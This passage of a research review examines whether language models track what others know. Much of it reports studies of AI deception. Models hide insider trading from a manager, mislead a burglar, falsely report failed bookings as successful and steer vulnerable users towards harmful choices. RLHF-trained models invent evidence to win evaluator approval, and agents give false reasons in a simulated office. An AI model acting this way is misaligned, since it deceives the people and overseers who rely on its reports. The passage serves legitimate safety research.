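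The low scores on the other two questions don't have this problem. A model that treated every character as unaware would pass them too, so a model that fails has used facts known only to the reader in its prediction. GPT-5 did so in about 36% of the behaviour questions, and it judged the character's behaviour unreasonable in 60% of the stories. The wording of the judgment question could partly explain the judgment result, but Gu and colleagues tried several variants on three earlier models, and none scored above 30%.

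Reminding a model of its own answer to the awareness question improved its scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgment. GPT-4o also improved, but reached only 42.2% on judgment. When the researchers combined the reminder with an instruction to think carefully about who is aware of what, all three models they tried averaged above 94%.

These models can predict behaviour from a character's knowledge once they are reminded what the character knows. Besides supplying a missing fact, the reminder hints that awareness matters. If one internal variable for Mary's knowledge automatically fed all three answers, the gap between them should be small. Karg and colleagues' chimpanzees showed a similar split between stealing food and following gaze.

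### Which failures have lasted

Models now rarely fail when asked directly what a character knows. GPT-3.5 scored 36.5% on SimpleToM's awareness question, and GPT-5 nearly always gets it right. Models' predictions of what the character will do have improved less steadily. GPT-5's behaviour score is the same as that of Claude 3 Opus, from early 2024, and lower than that of o1-preview, from later that year. SimpleToM was public before GPT-5 came out, but training on it should have raised GPT-5's scores, so contamination is unlikely to explain the low ones. Models released since GPT-5 may well do better.

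Models may also have remained sensitive to small changes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) cites two other 2026 papers alongside Ullman's as evidence that models answer inconsistently when a familiar story changes slightly.

### Finding out what someone knows

A story test gives the model all the information it needs, but in a real conversation the model may have to find out what the other person knows. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with a persuasion game called MindGames. The persuader, a person or a language model, exchanges messages with an observer, the *recipient*. The recipient must choose one of three proposals, and the persuader tries to get it to choose a particular one.

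Each proposal affects three things, such as the speed of AI development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine effects, while the recipient doesn't know four of them. The persuader can withhold facts but cannot state false ones. To win, it has to reveal two of the four missing facts and withhold the other two.

In one example, the persuader wants proposal A. The scores below, invented to fit this example, show how much the recipient likes each proposal given what it knows.

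| What the persuader reveals | A | B | C | Recipient chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| One advantage of A | 1 | 0 | 1 | C (it keeps its first choice in a tie) |
| One advantage of A and one drawback of C | 1 | 0 | 0 | **A** |
| These and two advantages of B | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

The recipient is a program that always picks the proposal that best fits its values. It answers truthfully if the persuader asks about its knowledge or values, but never volunteers information. The persuader sees a list of the recipient's knowledge and values in the *revealed* condition, and has to ask about them in the *hidden* condition.

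People won 29% of the hidden games and 22% of the revealed ones. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of the revealed games, but in the hidden condition it was not significantly above the 10% that the researchers used as chance. (The reported differences don't agree on its exact hidden score. It was 11 points behind people, which gives 18%, and 68 points below its own revealed score, which gives 10%.)

In the 2026 follow-up, o3, a later OpenAI model, won 65% of the revealed games and 6% of the hidden ones. In the hidden games, it asked 4.7 questions on average and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. A persuader that reveals six facts at random wins about 7.5% of the time, so in the hidden games o3 did no better than a persuader that ignores the recipient.

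Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates people's knowledge and wishes with what they do, but doesn't treat them as causes that it can discover and change. They list other explanations, including poor planning over several steps, limited working memory and confusion caused by such an uncooperative recipient.

The revealed games show that o3 can often choose what to say when it has a list of what the recipient knows. It may have failed in the hidden games only because it asked too few questions. A model could represent an observer's knowledge well and still not realise that it needs more evidence, and the scores can't be used to distinguish this from having no such representation. Seeing the list did not help people win more often, which shows that much of the difficulty lies in something other than finding out what the recipient knows.

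### Whether adapting to others is enough

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, think most of these benchmarks measure the wrong thing. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from *functional* theory of mind, choosing one's own actions well in response. They measure the second by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best possible response to its partner:

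regret = Σ (r*ₜ − rₜ),

where rₜ is the agent's reward in round t and r*ₜ is the reward that the best response would earn.

In the clearest example, language models played 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win earned 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. An agent that plays at random averages 0 points per round because it wins as often as it loses. It could earn 1 point per round by always playing the winning move, so its regret is 1 per round.

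Llama-2 70B predicted the opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, but its regret was 0.971, almost as bad as random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.048. Mixtral had a regret of 0.542, and a simple program that kept a table of past moves had a regret of 0.083. Both language models date from 2023, and Riemer and colleagues say that Llama 3 performed better, but the example shows that correct predictions can be poor evidence of how a model will act.

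Riemer and colleagues also argue that an agent can adapt to others without an explicit model of them. It might instead respond to a variable that correlates perfectly with what the other agent is considering, and they see no practical difference between this and an explicit model if the behaviour is right. They add that reinforcement learning methods without an explicit model can express the same behaviours as methods with one.

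This is correct for any fixed set of situations, but a correlation that is perfect in one set can fail in another. A policy that follows a cue can have zero regret in every test and still lose reward once the cue and the observer's knowledge disagree, and we couldn't predict this from its scores. Knowing what the methods can express doesn't help either, because that doesn't determine which policy training will find.

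The MindGames follow-up gives an example of success that didn't carry over. When people played the recipient, with values the researchers assigned them, o3 persuaded them in 51% of the hidden games while asking only 0.4 questions per game. Human persuaders succeeded in 34%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The recipients often volunteered what they knew or wanted, and they could accept the persuader's choice when they lost nothing by it.

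The researchers then calculated what the program would have chosen after reading the same messages. Both o3 and the human persuaders would have won only 2% of the games. When they actually faced the program, people won 29% and o3 won 6%. People could change their approach for a recipient that volunteered nothing, but o3 could not, and its 51% win rate against cooperative recipients did not reveal this.

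## Whether misleading behaviour follows the recipient's information

A model that deliberately misleads people would seem to need some idea of what they know. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, traces this argument to Wimmer's 1983 work on false beliefs. To deceive someone deliberately, an agent has to treat that person's false belief as a step towards its own goal, so it must understand that others can hold false beliefs. The argument is plausible, but a model can also make false statements by accident or out of habit.

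*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a program that flips two coins. One coin decides whether the program trades on inside information, and the other decides whether it admits this to the user. In a quarter of runs it trades and doesn't admit it, although nothing in the program depends on the user.

To find out whether a model takes the recipient into account, an experimenter can give it an event to hide and have a recipient ask about it. The experimenter varies only what the recipient already knows or can check, keeping the event, the question and the payoff the same. A model that uses the recipient's knowledge should deny the event less often to a recipient who already knows about it, because the denial can't mislead them, whereas a model that denies out of habit will do so just as often.

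Let P(D) be the probability that the model assigns to the deceptive answer and P(T) the probability of the truthful one. Shkolnikov measures the preference for deception as

q = P(D) / (P(D) + P(T)).

The effect of the recipient's knowledge is then

Δ = q(recipient unaware) − q(recipient aware).

An agent that issues denials out of habit, regardless of what the recipient knows, has Δ = 0. A positive Δ rules out that habit, but the agent could still be responding to other cues. For example, a language model learns what the recipient knows from sentences in its prompt, and it may respond to their wording, just as it can respond to the word "sees" in a false-belief story.

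### Four mistakes in interpreting a false statement

In a September 2026 preprint, Shkolnikov names four mistakes researchers can make when inferring deception from a model's output. The experiments use two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, so that Shkolnikov could read the scores they give to each possible answer.

*Deferred commitment* means treating a later report as evidence of an earlier choice. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was identical in every run, so the network was in the same state each time and could not have made different choices in different runs. Yet when Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, the models' answers ranged over all ten. When the prompt set the secret choice to option 8, the models gave that option about 99.9%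 of the answer probability. A model could similarly invent an account of what it had thought a recipient knew.

*Selection misattribution* means assuming that a model preferred whatever answer it gave. Language models usually pick each word at random, with higher-scoring words more likely, so a model can give a false answer even if the truthful one scored higher. Shkolnikov showed Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked yes/no questions about it. The sampling rule allowed a false answer in only 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false.

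This is why scores are used instead of sampled outputs. With enough samples, the share of false answers would also reveal an effect of the recipient's knowledge, unless the sampling rule discards unlikely answers. However, the scores cover only two fixed answers and leave out anything else the model might have said.

*Utility misattribution* is the mistake of treating a model's preference for a false answer as deceit without showing that the benefit of misleading someone contributed to that preference. The model may instead have misread the log. Experimenters can address this mistake by varying what the recipient knows, which changes whether the false answer can mislead them.

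*Emergence misattribution* means concluding that a model came up with a deceptive strategy by itself when the strategy may have come from its prompt or training. Shkolnikov gave the models a trading role, a goal of preserving gains, and a rule that admitting to inside information would forfeit them. Adding an explicit instruction to conceal the source raised the preference for concealment by another 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. The instruction therefore had a far larger effect than the goal and the rule. The models may still be able to work out such a strategy by themselves. Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment.

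### When the manager already knows

In the recipient experiment, the model plays Alpha, an automated trading system. A colleague, Sally, confidentially tells Alpha about a coming merger, and Alpha buys shares. After the announcement, a manager, Amy, asks about the trade, and the model has to answer yes or no. In the unaware condition, Amy knows only what Alpha's report tells her. In the aware condition, she has already received Sally's message and knows that Alpha had the information early. The report doesn't affect Alpha's gains in either condition.

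Shkolnikov asked the question in two forms, so that concealment sometimes required "no" and sometimes "yes". The table gives Δ in percentage points.

| Form of question | Concealing answer | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive, such as whether non-public information reached Alpha | no | 59 | 25 |
| Negative, such as whether the merger was unknown to Alpha | yes | 8 | 1 |
| Average | | 33 | 13 |

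Both models preferred concealment more when Amy was unaware. If the unaware wording had only made "no" more likely, the effect would have been negative in the second row. The difference between the rows does suggest that wording contributed. Suppose that Amy's knowledge shifts the answer by k points towards concealment and the wording shifts it by w points towards "no". For Gemma,

k + w = 59 and k − w = 8,

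which gives k = 33.5 and w = 25.5. For Qwen, k is 13 and w is 12. This is only a rough calculation, because shifts in probability don't simply add up near 0 or 1, but in both models the wording seems to matter nearly as much as Amy's knowledge.

Asking the question both ways cannot rule out an effect of repetition. The aware condition repeats the fact that the model has to admit, that someone told Alpha about the merger "before it was public". The repetition could make the truthful answer more likely in either form of the question, whatever Amy knows. A better control would use the same words in both conditions and change only whether Amy knows the fact they describe.

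The models may also have been keeping Sally's secret rather than trying to mislead Amy, and they would have no secret to keep once Amy had Sally's message. This explanation would still require the models to use what Amy knows, so it weakens the case that they were being deceitful more than the case that they track the recipient's information.

Shkolnikov tried to separate these possibilities in a follow-up with three levels of knowledge. Amy had no independent record of the trade's origin, a partial record or a complete one. The prompt also varied whether she would read the report, since it can't mislead her if she doesn't read it. The first run failed the checks that the models had understood the conditions. In the revised version, the partial record didn't work as an intermediate level, and the results did not show that a change in Amy's beliefs explained the original effect.

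The attempt to vary Alpha's payoff was also inconclusive, because the models did not reliably identify which answer would lose Alpha its gains. Under positive questions, telling Alpha to maximise returns increased concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, and still increased it by 3 and 4 points when concealment would forfeit them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, but it gives some reason to doubt that a model playing a profit-seeking trader chooses its answers by working out what is profitable.

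The recipient effect needs independent replication with matched wording, other models and more varied situations. Shkolnikov preregistered the comparison across all payoff conditions but gives figures only for the neutral one. The models answered without first writing out any reasoning, so the effect may differ in models that reason before they reply.

### Telling a burglar where the valuables are

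Earlier tests of deception usually kept the recipient's knowledge constant. Hagendorff (2023), in *Deception Abilities Emerged in Large Language Models*, gave ten models stories in which a burglar asks which of two rooms holds an expensive item. Each model was told "Only you know what is inside" and that it wanted to prevent the theft, and then had to point out one of the rooms.

GPT-4 pointed to the wrong room in 98.33% of these tasks and ChatGPT in 89.58%, while older models were near chance. To avoid familiar test items, Hagendorff wrote the basic tasks by hand, then used GPT-4 to produce 120 variants of each. According to the overview mentioned above, the reason for the improvement is still unclear. It could be the size of the newer models, memorised text or training on human feedback.

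The burglar is always ignorant, so a model could score 100% by following a rule of pointing burglars to the cheap item. The high scores are therefore little evidence that the models represent what the burglar knows. Hagendorff claims only that the models behave deceptively and explicitly avoids claims about their inner states.

In a harder version, which comes closer to the recipient test, a friend warns the model that the burglar expects a trick. The burglar should then go to the room the model does not point out, so the model should point to the room with the expensive item. Hagendorff also asked the models to predict where a trusting person and a suspicious one would look. The table gives the scores for the version with two rooms.

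| Task | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Predict where a trusting person looks | 98.75% | 99.17% |
| Mislead a trusting burglar | 89.58% | 98.33% |
| Predict where a suspicious person looks | 85.83% | 95.42% |
| Mislead a suspicious burglar | 5.83% | 11.67% |

A model following the rule about the cheap item would score 100% in the second row and 0% in the last, and both models scored close to that. Hagendorff observes that ChatGPT seemed to mistake the harder tasks for the easier ones. This fits the scores better than Hagendorff's other suggestion, that the models often lost track of which item was in which room. With only two rooms, losing track would by itself have left them right about half the time.

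GPT-4 could evidently predict what a suspicious person would do and still fail to use that prediction, much as later models in SimpleToM failed to use their own answers about what a character knew. An instruction to think step by step about everyone's intentions, beliefs and knowledge raised its score in the last row from 11.67% to 70%. In another version, GPT-4 had to put a label on one of two boxes, and it misled the suspicious burglar 62.08% of the time even without that instruction. These results are better evidence that it could use the recipient's expectations, although a model could also have reversed its answer whenever the prompt mentioned a suspected trick.

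### The simulated trader and the risk of being caught

Shkolnikov based the scenario with Amy on *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn. In their simulation, GPT-4 plays an investment manager who receives an insider tip. The model often traded on the tip and then hid that from its manager, although nobody had told it to lie. According to Shkolnikov's summary, the instructions about how the model should behave strongly affected whether it made the trade.

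The behaviour resembles deliberate concealment, but the setup allows a simpler explanation. The model may add a cover-up because stories about inside traders usually include one. It would be much less typical for a trader to try to hide a tip's source from a manager who already knows it, and a model that still wrote this would probably be following a habit of denial.

A different risk of being caught would not isolate the manager's knowledge either. If a successful lie earns G, a detected lie costs L and the chance of detection is r, lying pays when

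(1 − r)G > rL.

A model could respond to r as it would to any other stated risk, without representing what the manager knows or could find out. Shkolnikov's neutral payoff reduces this problem because the report doesn't affect the gains. But a trader caught lying to a manager might still expect other consequences, so the incentive isn't perfectly constant.

### Training on feedback from users

The models discussed so far had learned to mislead, if at all, before the experiment began. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained the behaviour into a model to see how it develops. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. In each round, they used the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as good examples and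 the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones.

In one setting, users ask for help with a booking, but the booking tool returns an error they cannot see. Users tend to give poor ratings when they hear about the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of booking.

Every user in this setting lacked the same information, so a model could earn good ratings by always reporting success after an error, without considering what the user could see. The robot hand that hovered in front of the object raises the same problem. An experimenter could test the trained model by telling it that the user's screen also shows the error. If the model still claimed success, it would be following a habit of reporting success after errors. A truthful reply would suggest that it takes into account what the user can see, provided that the added sentence didn't merely prompt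 it to mention the error.

Williams and colleagues also tried to filter harmful conversations out of the training data with a second model that could see the tool's responses. This stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the trained model learned to steer users away from booking instead. The change shows how strongly training favours whatever passes the filter, and it doesn't require the trained model to represent what the filter or the user can see.

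In a setting modelled on therapy, "gameable" users gave good ratings when the model encouraged their harmful wishes, such as to keep gambling, while other users preferred sensible advice. Short profiles described gameable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful wishes and to give the others appropriate advice.

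The profile made this much easier. Suppose a harmful reply gains as much with a gameable user as it loses with anyone else. The model should then give one only if the user is more likely than not to be gameable. When 2% of users are gameable, this requires a cue at least

0.98 / 0.02 = 49

times as common among them as among other users. A profile that says whether someone is gullible can easily meet that requirement.

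The researchers replaced the profile's description with a favourite colour to test whether its meaning mattered. Gameable users liked red and the others liked blue, with equal numbers of each. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the original profiles. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first. Targeting vulnerable people therefore doesn't require understanding why they are vulnerable, since a rule based on colour alone is enough.

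Another version had equal numbers of gameable and other users. Their opening messages were identical, so the model could tell them apart only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. The model was responding to something in the replies, but this could have been a pattern of words that correlated with good ratings.

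The distinction the model learned was also about what users would reward, not what they knew. A gameable user and an independent one could know the same facts about gambling. The therapy experiments are evidence that training can make behaviour depend on the individual recipient, but they don't show whether it can make a lie depend on the recipient's information.

### Training on human approval

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had human evaluators assess two small models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method Christiano and colleagues used for simulated robots. One model answered questions about long passages and had to argue for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The developers had not designed the reward to make either model deceptive.

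For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on human judgements about this kind of task and the other on general preferences between chatbots. For the programs, they rewarded the model if its code passed the two simplest tests available for the problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked code with a few simple tests.

They then recruited 35 people to judge the answers and 10 programming students to judge the code. Each evaluator had three minutes per answer or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements. The *false-positive rate* is how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer or program, measured on problems that the model got wrong both before and after training.

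| Task and reward | Evaluators' errors, before → after | False positives, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved of their output more often, by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points in the same order. Evaluators put in no less effort after the models were trained, using the full three minutes for the questions both before and after, and spending slightly longer on the programs. Models trained instead on whether their answers were correct misled evaluators far less often when their answers were wrong.

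Training made wrong answers more persuasive. The question-answering model cited invented statistics, chose supporting passages selectively and argued more consistently for the wrong choice. Incorrect programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but usually failed the evaluator's first test.

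Wen and colleagues think the model may have learned to predict and exploit tests written by people. A simpler explanation is that the model earned its reward by handling simple inputs, and the evaluators also tested simple inputs, so its wrong programs passed. Similarly, a confident argument with invented statistics can earn approval on average even if the model doesn't represent what a particular reader can check.

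The models received no information about who would judge their output, so they couldn't have adjusted to a particular evaluator. Williams and colleagues point out that models usually lack this information when the evaluators are paid, and can then learn only what works on average. Wen and colleagues did not compare evaluators of different ability.

An experimenter could add information about the evaluator to the training prompts, with some stating that the evaluator has only three minutes and others that the evaluator has plenty of time and the full set of tests. After training, the experimenter could test the model with prompts stating, in words that never appeared during training, that the evaluator has a copy of the correct answer. If the model then stopped inventing evidence, it would have applied something it learned about evaluators to a new kind of knowledge. If it continued, it might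 have a habit of inventing evidence, or it might not have understood the new description.

### Recognising a test and knowing what the tester knows

A model can recognise that it is in a test without representing what the tester knows. It may recognise the test from an artificial-looking prompt or an oddly convenient opportunity to lie, and this can change how it behaves towards everyone in the scenario. Representing what the tester knows requires tracking particular facts, such as whether the tester has the correct answer or can see a tool's error message.

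*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) provides a recent result on recognition from a simulated office where AI agents divide up tasks for the employees they represent. Alice and Carol have both told other colleagues privately that they don't want to work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents know this and are instructed to keep private matters private, but the agent chairing the discussion repeatedly asks them for a reason. Of 135 agents based on open-weight models that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. Of these, 41 made false claims and 66 presented a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

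Some models in this study showed substantial awareness that they might be in a test. Taraz and colleagues report that this awareness did not suppress deception, and they call for more research on its effect. The result doesn't show whether the models tracked what others knew, because the researchers could read every message, while the agent chairing the discussion couldn't read Alice's private ones. A model could recognise that researchers were watching and still expect the chair to believe a false reason.

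One experiment included a control that changed the motive. Alice's agent could accept a movable appointment at 4pm and use it as an excuse to miss a meeting with Bob. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 8 of 10 runs. When Alice had no wish to avoid Bob, the agents usually offered to move the appointment. The excuse therefore depended on the motive. The chair knew equally little in both versions, so the control doesn't show whether the excuse also depended on what the chair knew.

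Testing that would require a version in which the chair already knows that the appointment can move. Also varying whether the prompt describes the office as a simulation would give four conditions. If the agent's behaviour depends on recognising the test, it should differ between the simulated and apparently real offices even when the chair knows the same facts. If it depends on what the chair knows, it should differ within each office when only that knowledge changes.

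## Reading the observer's knowledge from internal states

Most of the tests so far use an agent's behavior to infer what it represents. Experimenters can also use a probe to look for the same information inside the network. Labash and colleagues fitted one to their gridworld agents and could usually decode whether the dominant saw the food. The meaning of such a result depends on how the experimenter builds the probe and on what other information the probe could be using.

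### Building and scoring a probe

For competitive feeding, the procedure has four steps:

1. The experimenter runs the trained agent through many scenes and records the activations of one layer at a fixed moment, such as just before the first move. A layer with 128 units gives a list of 128 numbers, h, for each scene.
2. The simulator labels each scene 1 if the dominant sees the food and 0 if it does not.
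3. The experimenter sets some scenes aside and trains a linear classifier on the rest, leaving the agent's own network unchanged. The classifier learns a list of weights w and a constant b, and estimates the probability that the dominant sees the food as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).
4. The experimenter counts how often the classifier is right on the scenes set aside.

The probe's score needs to be compared with a baseline that doesn't use the activations. If the dominant sees the food in 90% of the scenes, always predicting "sees" is right 90% of the time.

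The classifier is deliberately weak. A network computes its activations from its input, so they cannot contain any information about the dominant that the input lacked. A powerful classifier could compute the line of sight from the positions of the dominant and the food, so its success would be little evidence about the agent. A linear classifier can only add up weighted activations, so its success suggests that the network has already done most of the computation. Training the same classifier on the raw input is a way to check this.

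### Why a successful agent must carry the information

Suppose an agent always leaves the food when the dominant sees it and always takes it otherwise. Its choice then shows whether the dominant sees the food. The choice comes from the activations, so the activations must differ between the two kinds of scene, and a probe close to the output is almost certain to find the difference. If the agent chooses correctly in 95% of scenes, its choices identify whether the dominant sees the food in 95% of them. A probe with the same accuracy adds nothing to the behavioural score.

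This is equally true of task-specific computation and a reusable observer model. Both produce the same value in every feeding scene, so the same labels fit both. The probe can detect that value, but it can't show how many kinds of evidence determine it or how many decisions depend on it.

The argument applies only when the agent succeeds and its reward depends on what the observer sees. If a probe finds the right answers in the internal states of a network that keeps giving wrong ones, the network's behaviour did not guarantee that result. The argument also fails if the dominant is locked in a cage, because the agent can then take the food whatever the dominant sees. If the network still encodes what a caged dominant sees, that information does not help the agent get the food, although the network may just run its usual feeding computation whenever a dominant and food are in view.

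### When the probe reads only the cue

A probe can also score well on a network that doesn't represent what the observer sees. Suppose the direction the observer faces matches what it sees in 900 of 1,000 scenes. In the other 100, a barrier blocks its view or a mirror shows it the food behind it. A probe could then reach 90% accuracy on a network that represents only the direction the observer faces.

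| Observer faces food | Observer sees food | Original scenes | Decorrelated scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 450 | 250 |
| yes | no (barrier) | 50 | 250 |
| no | yes (mirror) | 50 | 250 |
| no | no | 450 | 250 |
| **Score of a probe that reads only direction** | | **90%** | **50%** |

In the original scenes, a probe that reads only direction is right in 450 + 450 cases. In the second set, where direction and line of sight are independent, the same probe is right in 250 + 250 cases, no better than guessing. A probe that reads line of sight would score 100% on both sets.

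The network may still contain the information even if the probe's accuracy falls to 50%. The probe learned from scenes in which direction was nearly as good a predictor as line of sight, and direction may have been easier to read. The experimenter should therefore also train a new probe on scenes where the two are decorrelated. If the new probe succeeds on held-out scenes, the network does encode what the observer sees.

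### What the controls can exclude

| Control | Warning sign | What could still explain a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The probe can fit arbitrary labels | The network encodes only a cue |
| Untrained network of the same design | The probe does nearly as well | Training taught the network only a cue |
| Decorrelated scenes | Accuracy falls to chance | The computation is specific to one task |
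| New observers or new evidence, same probe | Accuracy falls to chance | The policy doesn't use the information |

Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has enough adjustable weights to fit any labels, but not whether it relies on cues such as the observer's direction. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both the observer's direction and what it sees, so a probe that reads only direction would still score 90% on the real labels and fall to chance on the shuffled ones.

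An untrained network is a useful comparison because even random weights pass on much of the input. In the hide-and-seek experiment by Chen and colleagues, this comparison showed that training had added almost none of the information that the probe found in the fast hider.

The most demanding control is to test whether the probe transfers. An experimenter could train it on scenes where the observer sees the food being hidden, then apply it without retraining to scenes where a third party tells the observer where the food is. If the probe still works, the network represents both cases in a similar way, as a reusable observer model should. This result would not show whether the agent acts on that representation.

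### Intentions and strategies in reinforcement learning agents

Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, trained three agents to spread out over three landmarks without colliding. Each agent received its own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents, and its network had no memory. The researchers recorded 4,000 episodes after training. At each of the 25 time steps, they used a linear classifier to predict from one agent's activations where another agent would finish.

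In the first hidden layer, the classifier was right 50 to 70% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. It did worse on the raw input and on the second hidden layer, so the first layer had made the information easier to read. Some of this accuracy could reflect the agent's own plan. If the three agents always finished at different landmarks, a classifier that read only the agent's own destination could guess between the other two landmarks for each of the other agents and be right 50% of the time. Accuracy above 50% requires other information, perhaps which landmark the other agent was closest to.

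With the standard training method, each agent developed a favourite landmark, and the resulting uneven labels nearly spoiled the experiment. In one run, among episodes where the agents covered all three landmarks, one agent went to the same landmark 99% of the time, so always guessing that landmark would have been almost perfectly accurate. Matiisen and colleagues removed these preferences by shuffling the order of the agents in every episode, and the scores above come from the shuffled version.

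The preferences also limited transfer. When two scripted partners left only one landmark free, the agent with the strongest preference completed the task in 78% of episodes if that landmark was its favourite, and in 5% or fewer if it was not. Shuffling improved transfer too. The researchers measured only task success with these partners, so the test does not show whether the probe would have transferred to them.

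A second study used much more varied opponents. In *Representational Geometry of Social Inference and Generalization in a Competitive Game*, Ostrow, Yang and Seo trained a recurrent network to play matching pennies, in which one player wins if both choose the same side of a coin and the other wins if they choose different sides. The network played 310 opponents from three classes, including opponents that repeat a fixed pattern, and the opponent changed every 150 rounds. The network received only its own last choice and whether it had won.

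A linear classifier identified the type of opponent from the network's activations with 95% accuracy after 20 rounds and 100% after 50. It still worked after the network had played 450 rounds against other opponents. Ostrow and colleagues then changed the activations so that the classifier identified the wrong type, and the network's reward fell to chance. They changed the activations only in directions that did not directly affect the network's choice, so any effect on the choice had to be indirect. They don't report whether an equally large change in a random direction would have reduced the reward as much.

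The network also earned more reward than an untrained one against five new classes of opponent. For 129 of the 193 new opponents, its activations were close to those for an opponent from training, so it may have reused a strategy it already had. The researchers compared the trained and untrained networks' rewards, but not how well the probe worked on each. An untrained recurrent network also retains some information about recent rounds, which might be enough to recognise some opponents.

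Neither study tests for an observer's knowledge. Two competitors can want the same food while only one knows where it is, and they can follow the same strategy with different information. In both tasks, everyone has access to the relevant events, so the label "informed" would never vary and nobody could train a probe for it. An experimenter could make the label vary by hiding some rounds from the opponent while keeping its strategy the same.

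### Beliefs in the attention heads of a language model

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes directly on what a character believes, using the BigToM stories. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model, and repeated the experiments with DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Their probes read the outputs of *attention heads*, the components that move information between parts of a text. Mistral has 1,024 attention heads in 32 layers.

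The researchers gave the model a story followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", and recorded each head's activations at the last word. They labeled each case by whether the character believed the statement and, separately, by whether it was true.

| What Noor saw | Statement | True according to Noor | True in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| She saw the swap | almond milk | yes | yes |
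| She saw the swap | oat milk | no | no |
| She missed the swap | almond milk | no | yes |
| She missed the swap | oat milk | yes | no |

A probe on the best head predicted the facts with 97.8% accuracy, and probes on many other heads did nearly as well. Probes on most heads predicted the character's belief no better than chance, but the best, in a middle layer, reached 78.3%. Both figures are averages over 100 random splits. A probe that predicted both labels at once, with four possible answers, reached 79.0%, compared with 25% by chance.

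Zhu and colleagues picked these heads because they scored highest, which tends to exaggerate their accuracy. They tested the best ten against a threshold of 75% and corrected for only ten comparisons, although they had chosen those heads from about a thousand. The splits reused the same stories, so the narrow confidence interval for the best head, from 77.4% to 79.2%, understates the uncertainty about new stories.

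Across the four cases in the table, a probe that detected only whether Noor saw the swap would score 50% on her belief, because each kind of story has one statement she accepts and one she rejects. A probe that detected only whether the statement was actually true would also score 50%. If the network held these as two separate on–off features, the best linear combination would get one of the four cases wrong and score 75%. It would score 100% on one kind of story and 50% on the other, whereas the best head scored 80.7% on true-belief stories and 76.2% on false-belief stories. The network had therefore probably already combined the two facts.

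It could have done so with a rule about the words "sees" and "does not see". Tests on the BigToM stories cannot distinguish such a rule from a representation of what Noor believes.

The high accuracy for the facts may not depend on the stories. In many of the stories that Zhu and colleagues print, the change spoils something: a monkey eats the mangoes, a cat crushes the tomatoes, or the projector loses power. A statement that something is crushed or turned off is therefore likely to describe the current state, and a probe could learn this from the statement's wording alone.

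The survey *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* cites the two kinds of probe as evidence that the models distinguish their own belief from the character's. But the second label records only what is true in the story, and a network can encode that without treating it as its own belief. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, investigated the separate question of whether language models have beliefs, using probes for whether a statement is true. They report that large models do well on some of the philosophical criteria for belief and moderately on others.

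When asked directly what the character believed, Mistral was right in 95% of true-belief stories but only 33% of false-belief ones, so it mostly answered with the facts. Yet the best probe was right about 76% of the time in false-belief stories. Mistral's correct answers were too few to explain this accuracy, so its internal states contained information about the character's belief that its answers didn't reflect.

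### Steering along the probe directions

To find out whether this information could affect the answers, Zhu and colleagues changed the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. Each time the model produced a word, they added

α × σ × θ

to each head's activations, where θ is the chosen direction, σ is how much the activations normally vary along it, and α sets the strength. The direction that worked best came from the four-way probe and pointed towards "true according to the character, false in fact".

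| Forward belief questions | True belief | False belief | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, unchanged | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral, random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Mistral, towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Mistral, away from the facts | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Mistral, four-way probe direction | 85% | 66% | 58% |
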